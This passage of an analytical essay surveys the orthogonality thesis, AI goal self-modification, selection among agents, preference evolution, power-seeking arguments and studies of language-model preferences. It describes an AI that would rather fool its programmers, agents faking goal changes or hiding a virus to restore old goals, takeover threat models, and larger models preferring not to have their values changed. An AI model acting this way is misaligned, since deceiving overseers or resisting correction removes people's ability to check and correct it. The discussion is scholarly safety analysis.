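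The wording of a stipulation can also hide the disagreement. Mongin imagines one economist who says that people with enough food and access to basic education and healthcare aren't living in poverty, and another who says they are if they can afford nothing more. The second economist may know exactly what these people eat and how far they live from a clinic. The two disagree about whether to call this poverty because they disagree about how bad it is to have only the necessities.

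The two economists don't need to agree on a definition of poverty for the test, though. They can describe the food, the school and the clinic without using the word "poverty", and ask what each would do for the people concerned. The villagers can likewise leave out "freeloading", which one may apply to a hungry child at the egg stall and another may not.

Mongin also gives a reason to let people answer for themselves. A social scientist who tries to describe a trade unionist's values as a consistent set may find that some of them conflict. He then has to decide which to drop, and because logic doesn't determine the choice, he may keep the ones he shares. Anna could make the same mistake if she worked out on Bill's behalf what he "really" wants.

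### Values that grew out of beliefs

The test treats a person's values as separate from her beliefs, but many values may have begun as rough ways of dealing with facts. Scott Alexander's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) describes how this could happen with punishment. Punishing wrongdoers helps deter others, but few people have worked out the best way to deter crime. Instead, they feel angry when someone wrongs them. The anger becomes a belief that crimes put the world out of balance, and finally a conviction that wrongdoers ought to suffer even if their suffering prevents no crime.

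He tells similar stories about other values. Rules about sexual purity may have protected people from disease at a time when, by his account, about a tenth of city-dwellers had syphilis. A love of nature may come from a preference for places with food and water. In each case, people could keep the value after its original reason had gone. Someone may know that condoms and antibiotics have changed the risks and still think promiscuity is wrong.

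If Alexander is right, beliefs helped cause these values but didn't entail them, since people can drop the belief about disease and still value purity without contradicting themselves.

Explaining where the desire for retribution came from can't discredit it unless the same kind of explanation also discredits compassion. In a dialogue in Alexander's essay, one character calls the desire for retribution a misfiring of an old rule for keeping communities safe. The other replies that wanting to preserve Yellowstone National Park is a misfiring of an old rule for finding elk meat, and asks whether they should pave the park over. Alexander adds that one can say much the same about the wish to relieve suffering, since helping others once brought status and favours in return.

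People may also defend an inherited value with invented facts. Alexander says he would be nervous about touching a chair with HIV-infected blood on it, although he knows he couldn't catch the virus that way. He tries to admit that this is silly and leave it at that. He suspects that people with stronger feelings will look for plausible reasons why the experts are wrong. Arguing with those reasons one at a time could go on indefinitely, because the feeling doesn't depend on them. It is much faster to stipulate that the chair is safe and see whether the feeling remains.

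A more serious objection is that an old value may still be a good guide to facts that nobody has noticed. Alexander describes patients who couldn't digest food and lived on a fluid that doctors pumped into their veins. The fluid contained everything the doctors thought a body needed, but some patients developed a strange form of diabetes and died. The doctors eventually discovered that people need chromium, which any ordinary diet supplies. A person who stubbornly preferred real food, without being able to explain why, would have been better off than one who trusted the best theory of the day.

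Someone who refuses to accept a stipulation may therefore be sensibly cautious rather than evasive. Even if Bill can't say what is wrong with the camera, he may be responding to something about village life that neither he nor Anna understands. The test can show that they would choose differently given the facts they have listed, but they might agree if they knew everything that mattered.

### Beliefs and values that arrive together

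Political disputes are especially hard to sort into facts and values because people's moral and factual opinions tend to go together. A reviewer on the economics site Econlib says that if he knows whether someone thinks the rich have a moral obligation to pay higher taxes, he can confidently predict whether that person thinks stricter gun laws would reduce violent crime. It is odd that an opinion about what people owe each other should predict an opinion about the effects of a policy.

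One explanation is that a deeper outlook produces both. The economist Thomas Sowell traces such bundles to different views of how flawed human nature is. The book under review, Randall Holcombe's *Following Their Leaders*, offers a simpler explanation, that people attach themselves to a party, movement or leader and adopt the opinions that come with it. Holcombe points out that parties can reverse their positions and keep most of their supporters. The reviewer adds that many Republicans changed their views to match Donald Trump's, although some left the party instead.

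If Holcombe is right, people get both the moral opinion and the factual one from their party, so neither has to cause the other. The factory company in the earlier example created the same kind of correlation by the way it assigned goals and locations to its agents.

This makes the test harder to use. People who argue only to defend their side may refuse to suppose that the other side is right about guns. Others may accept the stipulation but report values that they took from their party and would drop if the party changed its position. The test would then correctly identify a difference in values, but not necessarily a permanent one.

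The bundles also make it tempting to judge a factual claim by the values of the person making it. Someone's opinion about taxing the rich may predict very well what he believes about gun laws, but finding out whether those laws reduce violence still requires looking at what happened to violence in the places that passed them.

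## How other agents can change what an agent wants

The agents in the mutual-aid pact kept their final goals whatever they learned about their neighbours, but other agents might not. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could rewrite its own goal so that others will deal with it. Competition can also change which goals are common without any agent changing its goal, if agents with some goals survive and copy themselves more than the rest. In both cases, facts about other agents help cause a final goal but don't entail it.

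### Exceptions to goal preservation

An agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. Bostrom adds that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as the other copies have the same goals.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still change its final goals on purpose:

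- Social signalling: others can see the agent's goals and use them to predict what it will do. An agent that nobody trusts will miss good deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it has.
- Social preferences: others may care what the agent wants, and it may change its goals to please them or to frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals: an agent might want to become compassionate, for example.
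- Storage costs: an agent may delete a rarely used part of its utility function to save memory.

People sometimes willingly accept changes in what they want. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if she doesn't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests that she may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want to be a parent and accept the change as part of it.

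In all four situations, the agent's current goals determine whether it makes the change. A paperclip maximizer that would get no extra paperclips from being trusted has no reason to start valuing promises. The exceptions therefore limit the claim that agents protect their goals, a separate claim from the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom also describes an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt the goal of helping them, because this would be evidence that they had decided to help it. But he points out that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal each time. Similarly, if a paperclip maximizer would produce more paperclips by keeping its promises as an honest agent does, it could do that without changing its goal.

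### Why good behaviour may not be enough

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that other agents sometimes respond to an agent's goal itself. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change your utility function. Pretending to change it wouldn't work, because the scanner would show that it was still the same.

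According to Miller and colleagues, an agent should change its utility function only if it expects to do better as measured by the old one. This usually requires that the agent care how others treat it and that they can see at least part of what it wants. It might show them its code, or let a trusted program inspect the code and report only the utility function. Its behaviour will also reveal some of its goals, unless it acts against its own interests to hide them.

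Their basic example is a promise to Alice, who has to act first. Suppose she can deliver enough ore for 100 paperclips, and wants a payment that would leave the factory agent with 30 fewer paperclips. Once the ore has arrived, the agent would gain nothing by paying her, so it wouldn't pay. Alice foresees this and keeps her ore.

The agent now adds a penalty of 50 to its utility function for breaking a promise, and shows Alice the code. After the delivery, paying will lower its utility by 30 and cheating will lower it by 50, so it will pay. Alice delivers the ore, and the agent ends up with 70 paperclips instead of none. Any visible penalty above 30 would have worked. An agent that judged the change by its original goal would make it, just as the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues refused a change that would have left it with fewer paperclips.

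Alice could ignore a threat from an agent that cared only about paperclips if punishing her would leave it with fewer of them. She would have to take the threat seriously if the agent visibly wanted revenge for its own sake. In 2008, Omohundro suggested this as a reason for an agent to change its utility function.

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can often rely on reputation instead. Miller and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, since an agent may gain more from a single betrayal than it loses in later business. An agent that can rewrite itself also has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can win back trust by changing its goals again. Once everyone knows that such changes are possible, declining to make one looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to how people would view a first date who declined to cast a spell on themselves that forced them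 to tell the truth, if anyone could cast it.

However, an agent can make a promise believable in other ways. The factory agent could leave something worth 50 paperclips with a third party, who would give it to Alice if the agent cheated. The agent would then pay her without wanting anything new. So the argument applies only where changing a goal takes fewer resources or is more convincing than such guarantees. That may be common among programs that can read each other's code, but nobody has shown how common.

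### Useful goals that aren't kind

Honesty is not always the most useful goal to adopt. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the agent would lose 100 paperclips if the castle were destroyed and 20 if the fields were raided.

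If everyone knows the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The agent then loses the castle half the time, for an average loss of 50. If everyone knows the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids, for a loss of 20. The agent is therefore better off if others know it can lie, but it would be better off if they knew it couldn't if a raid caused a loss of 60.

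Stubbornness can also benefit an agent. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would visibly hate to accept less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. Similarly, an agent that visibly hates giving in to blackmail is a poor target for it, and an agent that visibly wants to carry out its threats is a better blackmailer. A goal of resisting blackmail may be hard to write precisely. Miller and colleagues mention a barista who refuses to hand over a latte without $3.95, which an agent would presumably not want to treat as blackmail.

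In the oddest case, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it visibly changes its utility function to make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make huge numbers of green paperclips to torment it, which achieves its original goal of having more paperclips.

### Changes that go wrong

An agent that changes its goal also changes how it will judge later offers. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To build trust, each changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Their combined weight on paperclips stays the same, because the thumbtack maximizer gains the weight that the paperclip maximizer gives up.

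They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while surrender would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' new standard, war scores 50 and surrender scores 150, so both surrender. The former paperclip maximizer has agreed to each change of goal and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

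The agent could have prevented this by making its first change include a refusal to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal. Its ally would also want some protection, since the agent could otherwise soon erase its new desire for thumbtacks.

The other agents also have to worry about fraud. The best outcome for the paperclip maximizer is that others falsely believe it has changed its goal. It could even hide a virus near its code before sincerely changing, so that the virus would later restore the old goal. The changed agent wouldn't want its old goal back and would spend resources looking for the virus. These dangers make a change of goal less valuable, because partners will trust the change less and the agent must use resources to protect its new goal.

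### Competition among many agents

Miller and colleagues then consider an extreme environment in which many agents need the same scarce resources, and any agent that falls slightly behind the others dies. The agents all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition.

Each day, every agent meets another at random and they play a game. An agent earns more resources if its utility function gives more weight to influencing others, for instance by being a loyal ally. This weight is p, and the agent's original goal gets the remaining 1 − p. If one agent raises p from 0.5 to 0.51, it earns slightly more, and its competitors must do the same or die. This continues until p is close to 1 and every agent gives almost no weight to its original goal.

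If the agents could agree on a limit for p, they could all keep more of their original goals. Since they can partly see each other's goals, they could sometimes catch an agent that cheats. But an agent might secretly show a more attractive utility function to a single neighbour.

Even in this environment, the agents may not end up with the same goal. Miller and colleagues call convergence "merely a possibility", partly because the best goal can depend on what everyone else wants. The $100 negotiation shows how. Suppose a flexible agent splits the money equally with another flexible agent but accepts $20 from a stubborn one, and two stubborn agents get nothing. If a share q of the population is stubborn, the average earnings are:

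- stubborn: 80(1 − q)
- flexible: 50(1 − q) + 20q

Stubborn and flexible agents earn the same on average when 60% of the population is stubborn (q = 0.6). If fewer are stubborn, stubbornness pays better, so more agents will adopt it, and if more are, flexibility pays better. The population therefore settles at 60% stubborn, where agents earn an average of $32, though they would all earn $50 if everyone were flexible.

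A paperclip maximizer would probably keep some interest in paperclips even under intense competition, because it would accept only changes to its goals that it expected to produce more paperclips. In the story that opens the paper, the agent ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of the weight in its goals. But by then it controls so much that the resources it uses for paperclips could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

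### Every environment or some environment

Miller and colleagues titled their January 2020 preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, and added "Strong" to the title before publication in December. Their strong thesis applies to every environment, while their weak thesis requires only one suitable environment for each pairing of intelligence and goal.

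An agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need their trust, so it can remain a pure paperclip maximizer, which is enough to support the weak thesis. An agent that has to bargain with a few powerful others will probably change its goal somewhat, and one in the extreme environment may give up nearly all of it. The last two cases count against the strong thesis, because in them a highly intelligent agent wouldn't go on wanting only paperclips.

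This argument does not affect the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, as Arbital defines it, because the weak form requires only that at least one agent be possible for each goal. Arbital's strong form also differs from the claim that Miller and colleagues reject. The strong form compares an agent that wants paperclips with one that makes them for pay. Alice would have no more reason to trust the paid agent, which would rather keep its money than pay her, and both agents could gain by adding the same penalty.

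The paperclip maximizer is at a disadvantage mainly against agents that valued promises from the start. Even then, the disadvantage comes from how others treat it, and it may plan as well as anyone. But if they refused to sell it computing power, its goal would limit its intelligence. This would count against the strong form of the thesis in worlds where other agents can read goals and control the resources needed for thinking.

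The argument also doesn't make goals follow logically from facts, because what each agent comes to want depends on what it wanted before. A staple agent that dealt with Alice would add the same penalty and still want staples. An agent whose final goal was to cheat people would have no use for the penalty, though it could agree with the others about everything Alice would do.

Miller and colleagues expect intelligence and goals to be correlated, because a more intelligent agent will understand game theory better and see more opportunities to gain by changing its goals. If people build AI systems that can rewrite their goals and prove to others that they have, that would be a reason to doubt the developmental claim. So far the evidence consists of thought experiments.

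Such changes could sometimes benefit people. In the story, an AI's programmers are afraid of it and could switch it off, so it changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It still cares about people after it becomes strong enough to kill everyone. If it had been kind only to serve other goals, it would have stopped then. But the AI would have preferred to fool the programmers, and it really changed its goals only because they were likely to catch it if it didn't. People therefore need to be able to check an AI's goals while they still have power over it. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the case for worrying about AI.

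### Selection for more intelligence

Selection can change which goals are common in a population even if every agent keeps its own. Suppose half the agents want paperclips and half want staples, but the ones that want staples copy themselves twice as fast. Most agents will soon want staples.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. The essay distinguishes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary, simple goals remain a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace accepts the logical claim but rejects the empirical one, and expects that the winners among agents that compete and improve themselves will want intelligence itself.

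The argument assumes that keeping a simple goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximizer has to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that want power or intelligence directly. Even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition went on for long enough.

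Suppose an intelligence-seeker's resources grow by 10% a year and a paperclip maximizer's by 9.9%. If they start with the same amount, the intelligence-seeker will have about 2.5 times as much after 1,000 years and about 8,900 times as much after 10,000.

Some of these disadvantages may apply to both agents, though. Neither "intelligence" nor "paperclip" is a basic term of physics, so an agent that wants more intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence when its ontology changes. A reader of the essay pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, including different kinds of mathematics. A paperclip maximizer can also delay making paperclips and devote all its resources to growth while it still has rivals. The essay accepts that an agent with a simple final goal can pursue intelligence as a means, but expresses doubt that the goal would survive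 centuries of reflection and surprises.

The essay concludes, partly from the example of humans, that a crude drive, such as wanting to explore the next valley, becomes wider and more abstract when a creature becomes intelligent. An alien that watched a rocket launch or saw the Large Hadron Collider would hardly guess that the builders had evolved to collect calories and impress mates. This describes some people fairly, but many of them still want food and a mate. The example suggests more clearly that intelligence adds goals than that it replaces them all with one.

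The essay accepts that "lock-in" is a strong objection. A paperclip maximizer might win once and then prevent anyone from competing with it again. In the example above, if it began with 1,000 times its rival's resources, it would stay ahead for about 7,600 years, plenty of time to get rid of the rival. The essay replies that permanent control would be extremely difficult, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully imagine. That difficulty would give a paperclip maximizer an excellent reason to stay intelligent, but no reason to stop wanting paperclips.

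The essay also calls it contradictory that an agent could be clever enough to win yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that the agent would notice but wouldn't care. People know their own values are accidents of evolution and still care about them.

### Replies to the selection argument

Several readers thought the essay attacked a claim that isn't part of the orthogonality thesis. One argued that the weak and strong forms both concern what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. On this reading, neither form implies that every goal is equally likely to emerge when minds grow in competition with each other, a claim the reader called "trivially false". The essay's author replied that the strong form treats intelligence and goals as orthogonal, and that the essay disputed this.

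The critics are right about the weak form, which the essay accepts, and mostly right about the strong form. A disadvantage unique to paperclip maximizers would count against the strong form, but the essay doesn't show that one exists. Its real target is close to the developmental claim. If increasingly capable agents reliably came to want more intelligence, their capability would strongly influence their goals. People sometimes use the orthogonality thesis to dismiss such predictions, but a claim about which designs are possible can't refute them.

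One commenter questioned the prediction by pointing to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well. Similarly, small programs that used few resources to copy themselves and took useful parts from each other might defeat a few highly intelligent ones. The author replied that ants don't compete with humans for control of the world, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

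Another reader argued that thinking takes energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that uses more energy than it helps to gain. If technology eventually stopped improving, simple machines that spread through space and consumed everything might outcompete more intelligent agents. The essay's defenders noted that the cleverest species on Earth has also gained control of the most energy. That is a single case, from a period when many inventions were still left to make.

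The essay says its argument would lose support if AI models kept their literal training targets through large changes in ontology, or if agents with narrow goals routinely beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments. It doesn't predict that the winners would be kind. They might not care whether humans survived, and a machine that wants to think more could use human land and energy as readily as one that wants paperclips.

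### What evolution puts into a mind

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper by Francis Heylighen, uses biology to support a stronger claim. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that could kill it. Its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection, which would otherwise have eliminated animals that ate such berries. The paper calls a mechanism like this a "vicarious selector". Bitterness is unpleasant and also predicts illness, so in this case the animal's knowledge and values are hard to separate.

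Evolution has added many such mechanisms, including pain, fear and curiosity. They often conflict, and nothing in the animal combines them into a single utility function. The paper argues that they also make intelligence possible, because they direct an animal's attention to the few features of a complicated world that matter.

The paper argues that without such a filter, an agent would have to consider every possibility. A chess player with about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns would face 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. The paper concludes that an agent devoted to a single goal could never be flexible enough to be dangerous.

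If this were true of every possible design, it would refute the weak form. But chess programs can't examine 4 × 10^88 games either, and they play superbly by estimating which positions tend to lead to a win. Winning is their only goal, and what they treat as relevant serves that goal. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to track the price of iron and ignore birdsong.

The paper objects that rules of thumb for one kind of problem often fail on others. Any agent with a broad goal faces this difficulty, whether it wants to make paperclips or save lives. The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what matters, but not that it needs an animal's final goals.

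According to the paper, natural selection promotes selfishness because organisms compete for resources and come to treat others as rivals. The paper traces wars, coups and the desire for status to this competition. It predicts that AI will be different because developers and users select it for usefulness, through training and the market.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Natural selection doesn't always favour selfishness, even among creatures that compete. Economists study why with the "indirect evolutionary approach", which *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari with pioneering in 1992. As *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains, agents in these models have fixed preferences in the short run and do whatever satisfies them best. Over the long run, the preferences that bring the most material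 payoff, such as food or offspring, become more common.

An agent that prefers something other than material payoff will sometimes give up payoff to satisfy that preference. But if other agents can see the preference, they will treat the agent differently, which may indirectly benefit it. Alice's ore is an example of both effects. Here, though, nobody chooses the preference for its benefits, and those who happen to have it leave more descendants.

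The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows why visibility matters. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a share x of agents are reciprocators, who want to cooperate with other reciprocators and defect against everyone else, and the rest are selfish.

If everyone can see what everyone else wants, reciprocators get 3 from each other and 1 from selfish agents. When reciprocators make up a share x of the population, they average 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, while selfish agents always get 1. With x = 0.1, reciprocators average 1.2, so they become more common.

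If agents can't see each other's preferences and a share x of them are reciprocators, a reciprocator that cooperates gets 3x on average, because it gets nothing when a selfish agent exploits it. A selfish agent gets 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is always more. Selfish agents therefore spread until the remaining reciprocators expect to be exploited and defect too. From then on, both kinds get 1. The reciprocators may survive, but their preferences no longer affect what anyone does.

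Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved general results about which outcomes are stable when preferences evolve. If agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which roughly means that the agents couldn't do better on average by behaving differently. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could get more material payoff by changing only its own behaviour. Universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore can't be stable when preferences are hidden, because the only Nash equilibrium is universal defection.

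For outcomes in which agents don't choose at random, these conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. One exception is that some inefficient outcomes are stable when nobody can see preferences but can become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing them. Suppose two reciprocators recognize each other only 1% of the time, both know when it happens, and otherwise defect. They will average 1 + 0.02x, slightly more than selfish agents get.

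*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that the exception Dekel and colleagues found depends on how reliably agents see each other's preferences. In that case, agents rarely see them, but what they see is always correct. If the signal is almost uninformative instead, every outcome in which each agent would strictly lose by changing its behaviour remains stable, however often the signal arrives. A reciprocator that relied on a signal barely better than a coin toss would help selfish agents almost as often as other reciprocators.

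Visible preferences also give selfish agents a reason to disguise themselves. A selfish agent that passed for a reciprocator would get 5 from every real reciprocator it met. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* therefore lets the abilities to detect, hide and fake preferences evolve along with the preferences. Miller and colleagues had the same worry about agents that only pretend to have rewritten their goals.

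Unconditional cooperators can also do well without reading anyone's preferences if they mostly meet each other. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of meeting its own type and otherwise meets someone at random from a population that is half selfish and half unconditional cooperators. The cooperators average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, while the selfish agents average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Cooperation spreads because most of its benefits go to other cooperators.

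All these models are compatible with the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference and then work out which ones last. This starting point resembles orthogonality, since agents with any preference can choose their best available action. The models don't test the strong form, because they compare the payoffs of different preferences, not how well the agents think. But they make the developmental claim less plausible for AI systems that survive by competing with each other, if greater capability helps those systems detect or hide goals.

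Selection does not always favour generous preferences. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) notes that economists use the same approach to explain vengeance and punishment as well as altruism and fairness. A visible taste for revenge can protect an agent from theft, much as it made the threat to Alice believable.

Agents may also come to be kind only to their own group. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the usual models are incomplete because they ignore how preferences affect whom agents meet. When agents can choose their partners, evolution can favour those that want efficient cooperation and prefer their own kind. AI systems with such preferences might treat each other fairly but exclude humans, especially if humans had little to offer or couldn't prove their intentions.

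## What the thesis does and does not tell us about trained AI systems

Training, like competition, might make some goals far more common than others, even if nearly all goals are possible. Most of today's advanced AI systems are language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing and which companies then train further to act as assistants. How these systems behave, and whether they have final goals at all, depends heavily on their training. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle either question, though people often use it as if it did.

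### From possible to likely

Suppose 1,000 final goals are possible for a highly intelligent AI, and only one is safe for humans. A training method that picked goals at random would produce the safe one 0.1% of the time. A method that was 9,000 times as likely to produce the safe goal as each of the others would do so about 90% of the time. The weak form is true in both cases, because all 1,000 goals are possible.

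The Effective Altruism Forum post that polled readers about the thesis argues that people who worry about AI often shift between three claims. The first, and easiest to defend, is that almost any motivation can go with high intelligence, so AI won't necessarily be friendly. The second is stronger: AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The third and strongest is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so an AI's goals are like a random draw from a huge set of goals, hardly any of which are compatible with human survival. Arguments about which agents are possible support only the first claim.

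Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Almost all of them want to avoid destroying the world, and they test their systems and retrain the ones that misbehave. This makes trained systems much more likely to have goals that look safe in testing, though some of those goals may not be safe.

Training can also favour goals that nobody intended. If programmers reward an agent only for finishing the game Minecraft, it will almost never finish by accident, so it will learn very little. If they also reward it for exploring and gathering materials, it will learn to play much better, but it may come to pursue those things for their own sake. This training method then links skill to those goals, even though a skilled agent that wanted only to finish the game is possible.

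Defenders reply that they consider the thesis obvious and use it only to block the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent AI will automatically be kind, not to forecast what AI will want. That fits Armstrong's account of his own paper, and mostly fits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom does suggest there that, without special effort, the first superintelligence may have some pointless goal such as calculating pi, but he relies on the additional premise that simple goals are easier to build in than human values. That premise applies better to programs whose designers write the goal by hand than to language models, since language models learn about kindness and pi from the same text.

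The defenders' reply seems right, but it leaves the thesis with a modest role. Someone who is 95% sure that advanced AI will be safe, purely because it will be intelligent, has to give up that reason if she accepts the thesis. Her new estimate should depend on what she knows about training, and it could be 5% or 95% again.

### What an argument for catastrophe needs

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that AI will take power from humanity. An AI is "aligned" if it wants what people want it to want. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

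- People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

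*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the orthogonality thesis in arguing that, if agents tend to seek power by default, developers can't be very confident that they have trained this tendency out of an agent before they release it. The thesis implies that an agent's being very intelligent is no reason for such confidence. The conclusion also depends on alignment being difficult, or at least difficult to verify, and the paper leaves open whether it will be.

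If each of Carlsmith's six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. At 95% each, it would be about 74%. Even 26% would be alarming, but nearly all the work of reaching either figure is estimating the premises, and a proof of the orthogonality thesis would barely change those estimates for someone who already accepted it.

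Thorstad concentrates on power-seeking. In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers what agents will probably pursue from what would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may turn down something useful because getting it would damage something else it values.

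Carlsmith's argument also requires agents to seek power to an extreme degree. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want permanent control over humanity. So a critic can accept that AI agents will seek some power and still doubt that they will seek enough to cause a catastrophe.

Misalignment comes in degrees too. In Thorstad's example, an AI that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. The argument depends on AIs caring far too little about humans losing power, or caring so much about something else that it outweighs the loss.

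Small-scale failures do happen. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons.

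This is good evidence that language models understand instructions better than the tomato agent did, but much weaker evidence about what they would do. An AI could give an excellent answer about tumours without being motivated to act on it, just as an amoral professor can give excellent ethical advice.

### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that covers every way of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could be in. Roughly, if one choice leaves the agent with more options than another, it is the better choice under at least as many shuffles as the other. Because a switched-off agent has only one option, staying on is the better choice under most shuffles.

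Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four states, either off or in one of three rooms. If the states all have different rewards, being off has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. Staying on is best in the other three quarters.

Thorstad responds by adding Dreamland, a place that agents can never leave and that contains many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 of the 100 states, one of its states is best in 96% of shuffles. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there to count sheep. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states isn't a good way to predict what agents will do.

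An actual agent follows the rewards it has, so the theorem's count of shuffles matters for a forecast only if training is about as likely to produce one shuffle as another, and the theorem doesn't show that it is.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the idea more support. It represents complete ignorance about what an agent wants with a randomly generated utility function, and finds that power is useful for most such functions. But it proves that options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For instance, whether a warehouse of steel or computers gives an agent more power may depend on whether it wants paperclips or mathematical proofs. The prediction that agents will pursue power becomes more reliable when an option offers nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve any goal.

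It is reasonable to start by assuming nothing about what an unknown alien wants. People can question a language model thousands of times and compare it with other models, so it would be odd to keep assuming nothing about what it wants.

### Do larger models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, because models don't always give the same answer.

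They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. If the parrot's average utility is 1 unit above that of property rights, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

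The utilities explained larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had utilities more similar to each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues call "utility convergence". They suggest, but didn't test, that this happens because companies train their models on much of the same text.

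The preferences weren't all reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Larger models generally chose against outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, but they also chose more strongly than smaller models against having their own values changed.

If capability itself leads models to the same preferences, that seriously weakens the developmental claim. If models share preferences because they learned from the same text, the claim is weakened less, because more capable models might have absorbed that text more thoroughly, and different text might have given them different preferences.

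Some of the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found could also come from larger models answering more consistently. Suppose all the models have the same underlying preferences, but smaller ones answer more randomly. If the random part varies as much as the real preferences do, the correlation between two models will be about 0.5. If it varies only a quarter as much, the correlation will rise to 0.8, even though the preferences haven't changed. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models answered more decisively.

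### A stricter test of coherence

A model's choices could fit a utility function well and still go wrong in new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took statements from the same list and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each. They kept 100 of these "ladders", each with seven versions ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

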